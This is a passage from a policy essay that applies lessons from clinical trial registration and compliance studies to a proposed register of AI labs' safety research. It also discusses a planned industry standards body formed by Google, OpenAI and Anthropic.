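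The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but many researchers ignored it until leading medical journals said they would reject papers on unregistered trials. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005, around the journals' deadline. The journals had leverage because researchers badly wanted to publish in them, even though the journals couldn't fine anyone.

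Registration doesn't guarantee an honest report, but without it outsiders couldn't check the report against the original plan. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals with the outcomes the researchers had said in advance they would measure. They found discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter in 58 of the trials, and the journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

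### Legal duties without penalties, and voluntary policies

American law has required the sponsors of many trials to report results on the register since 2007, and detailed rules took effect in January 2017. Results are generally due within a year of the trial's main completion date. Sponsors that miss the deadline face fines of more than $10,000 a day.

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 36%, or about 1,500 trials, had not reported at all. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. The odds of complying were about three times as high for trials run by industry as for those run by universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government, perhaps because companies employ people to handle regulatory paperwork.

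The government had not collected any fines. In the earlier model of the decision to publish, p was close to 1 because anyone could look up an overdue trial, but sponsors had learned that R was small. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma. The agency said that most sponsors complied after receiving its preliminary letters, which suggests that many sponsors with missing results needed only a credible reminder. Similarly, a British parliamentary committee wrote to universities in 2019 about their unreported trials, and their reporting improved substantially even though the committee couldn't fine them.

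Drug companies also have voluntary policies on openness, which are closer to what AI companies have promised. In *Pharmaceutical companies' policies on access to trial data, results, and methods* (2017), Goldacre and colleagues audited 42 companies' policies. Of 23 large companies, 21 promised to register all their trials and 22 promised to share summary results. But the policies often had no deadline. Only six of the 23 covered trials of unlicensed medicines and unapproved uses, whose results a company has the least commercial reason to release. Some policies were also internally inconsistent.

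The audit measured what companies promised but not whether they kept those promises. After seeing the results, several companies said they would change their policies, and a few did so at once. In a similar exercise, Miller and colleagues (2019) scored 12 large drug companies on sharing trial data. Three fully met the standard. After the researchers gave the companies their scores and a chance to respond, three companies amended their policies, and the median score rose from 63% to 80%.

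This is encouraging for AI trackers, though changing a policy is much easier for a company than releasing an unwelcome result. Only 41% of trials met a legal deadline even though anyone could spot a breach, so AI companies are unlikely to do much better at publishing research under voluntary promises that nobody can check.

### Adapting a register to AI research

A clinical trial has an obvious beginning, because an ethics committee must approve it and a first patient must enrol. AI research is messier. A researcher may run 30 small experiments in a week, abandon most of them and discover something important while looking for something else. If a lab had to register every experiment, most entries would be trivial and researchers would soon resent the requirement.

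Labs could start by using computing power to decide which safety studies to register, since researchers at large labs usually have to request it for big experiments. A lab could register any safety study that needed more than a set amount, and add smaller ones once someone had circulated written findings. The second rule is weaker because researchers would already know the result and might avoid writing it up, but it would still cover important discoveries that began as minor experiments.

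Researchers would need to be free to change their plans. ClinicalTrials.gov lets them update an entry and keeps every earlier version with its date. An AI lab could record that it dropped one question in March and took up another in April. Outsiders should treat such changes as normal unless the lab keeps dropping questions just after the first results come in.

Some AI findings are dangerous in a way that few drug trials are, and attackers might learn where to look from a study's title alone. Clinical trial rules offer a partial precedent for secrecy: the American register can hold back entries on medical devices that the FDA hasn't yet approved or cleared, and a company seeking approval for a new product can delay reporting results. An AI register could accept sealed entries. The public would see that a study exists, when it began and when someone will next review the secrecy, and an independent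 official would read the rest.

Completeness is harder to ensure. Patients, doctors and ethics committees know that a trial is taking place, whereas only a few employees of one company may know about an AI study. An internal register of withheld papers has the same weakness. An auditor could estimate how many studies are missing with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the auditor finds 100 safety studies in the computing records and 80 through an anonymous staff survey, with 64 appearing on both lists. The survey found 64% of the studies in the computing records. If it also found 64% of all studies, the total is 80 ÷ 0.64, or 125.

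If the company's register had only 90 entries, about 35 of the estimated 125 studies would be missing from it. A company that had published 60 studies could claim a published share of 67% from its own register, but the better estimate would be 48%. The method assumes that a study's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Very secret studies may be missing from both lists, which would make the true total higher and the published share lower.

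A register would also need someone to penalise omissions. AI conferences could copy the medical journals and refuse safety papers from companies that don't register their studies. The rule would have to apply to the whole company, because a company that wants to hide a study won't submit it to a conference. This would put some pressure on labs whose scientists want to present their work. It would also punish researchers for their managers' secrecy, and companies that no longer care much about conferences could ignore it.

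### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies themselves may create a body that could keep a register. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three labs hoped to have the body running by early 2027, with no government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

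*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would write rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and set out how outside auditors can qualify. Publishing research isn't among these tasks. But *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that the authority would work out how labs should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. That could cover the model reports they promised the White House, and the working group could extend that work to safety research without changing the authority's purpose much.

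An industry body would have some advantages as a tracker. Its staff could hold confidential entries from all three labs and publish only the totals. Each lab would know that its main rivals had the same duty, so publishing would put it at less of a disadvantage than if it published alone. Member companies could also sign a contract letting the body inspect their records, access that no university researcher can demand.

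Competition law might complicate this, since a register would contain rivals' research plans. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain dangers. The authority could reduce the problem by hiding each member's entries from the others.

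The larger doubt is about enforcement. The labs modeled the planned body on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms under SEC supervision. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious threat because most firms that deal in securities with the public must belong to it. But an AI company could leave a voluntary authority and keep selling its models, and Stan notes that the planned body's enforcement powers haven't been set out.

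Its independence is uncertain too. According to 李, the working group has considered Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, as possible scientific advisers, though it had not approached everyone on its list. Both know the subject well, but Christiano would be helping to judge a company that his board controls, and Barnes would be advising a body founded by companies that METR reviews. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to take part in the first round of assessments, so the register would also be incomplete at first.

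The authority could still start small, by collecting an audited annual count of completed and withheld safety studies from each member. It would publicly revoke the certification of any member that refused or submitted false figures. Large customers and insurers could then make certification a condition of doing business, which would give the authority some of the power that FINRA gets from the law.
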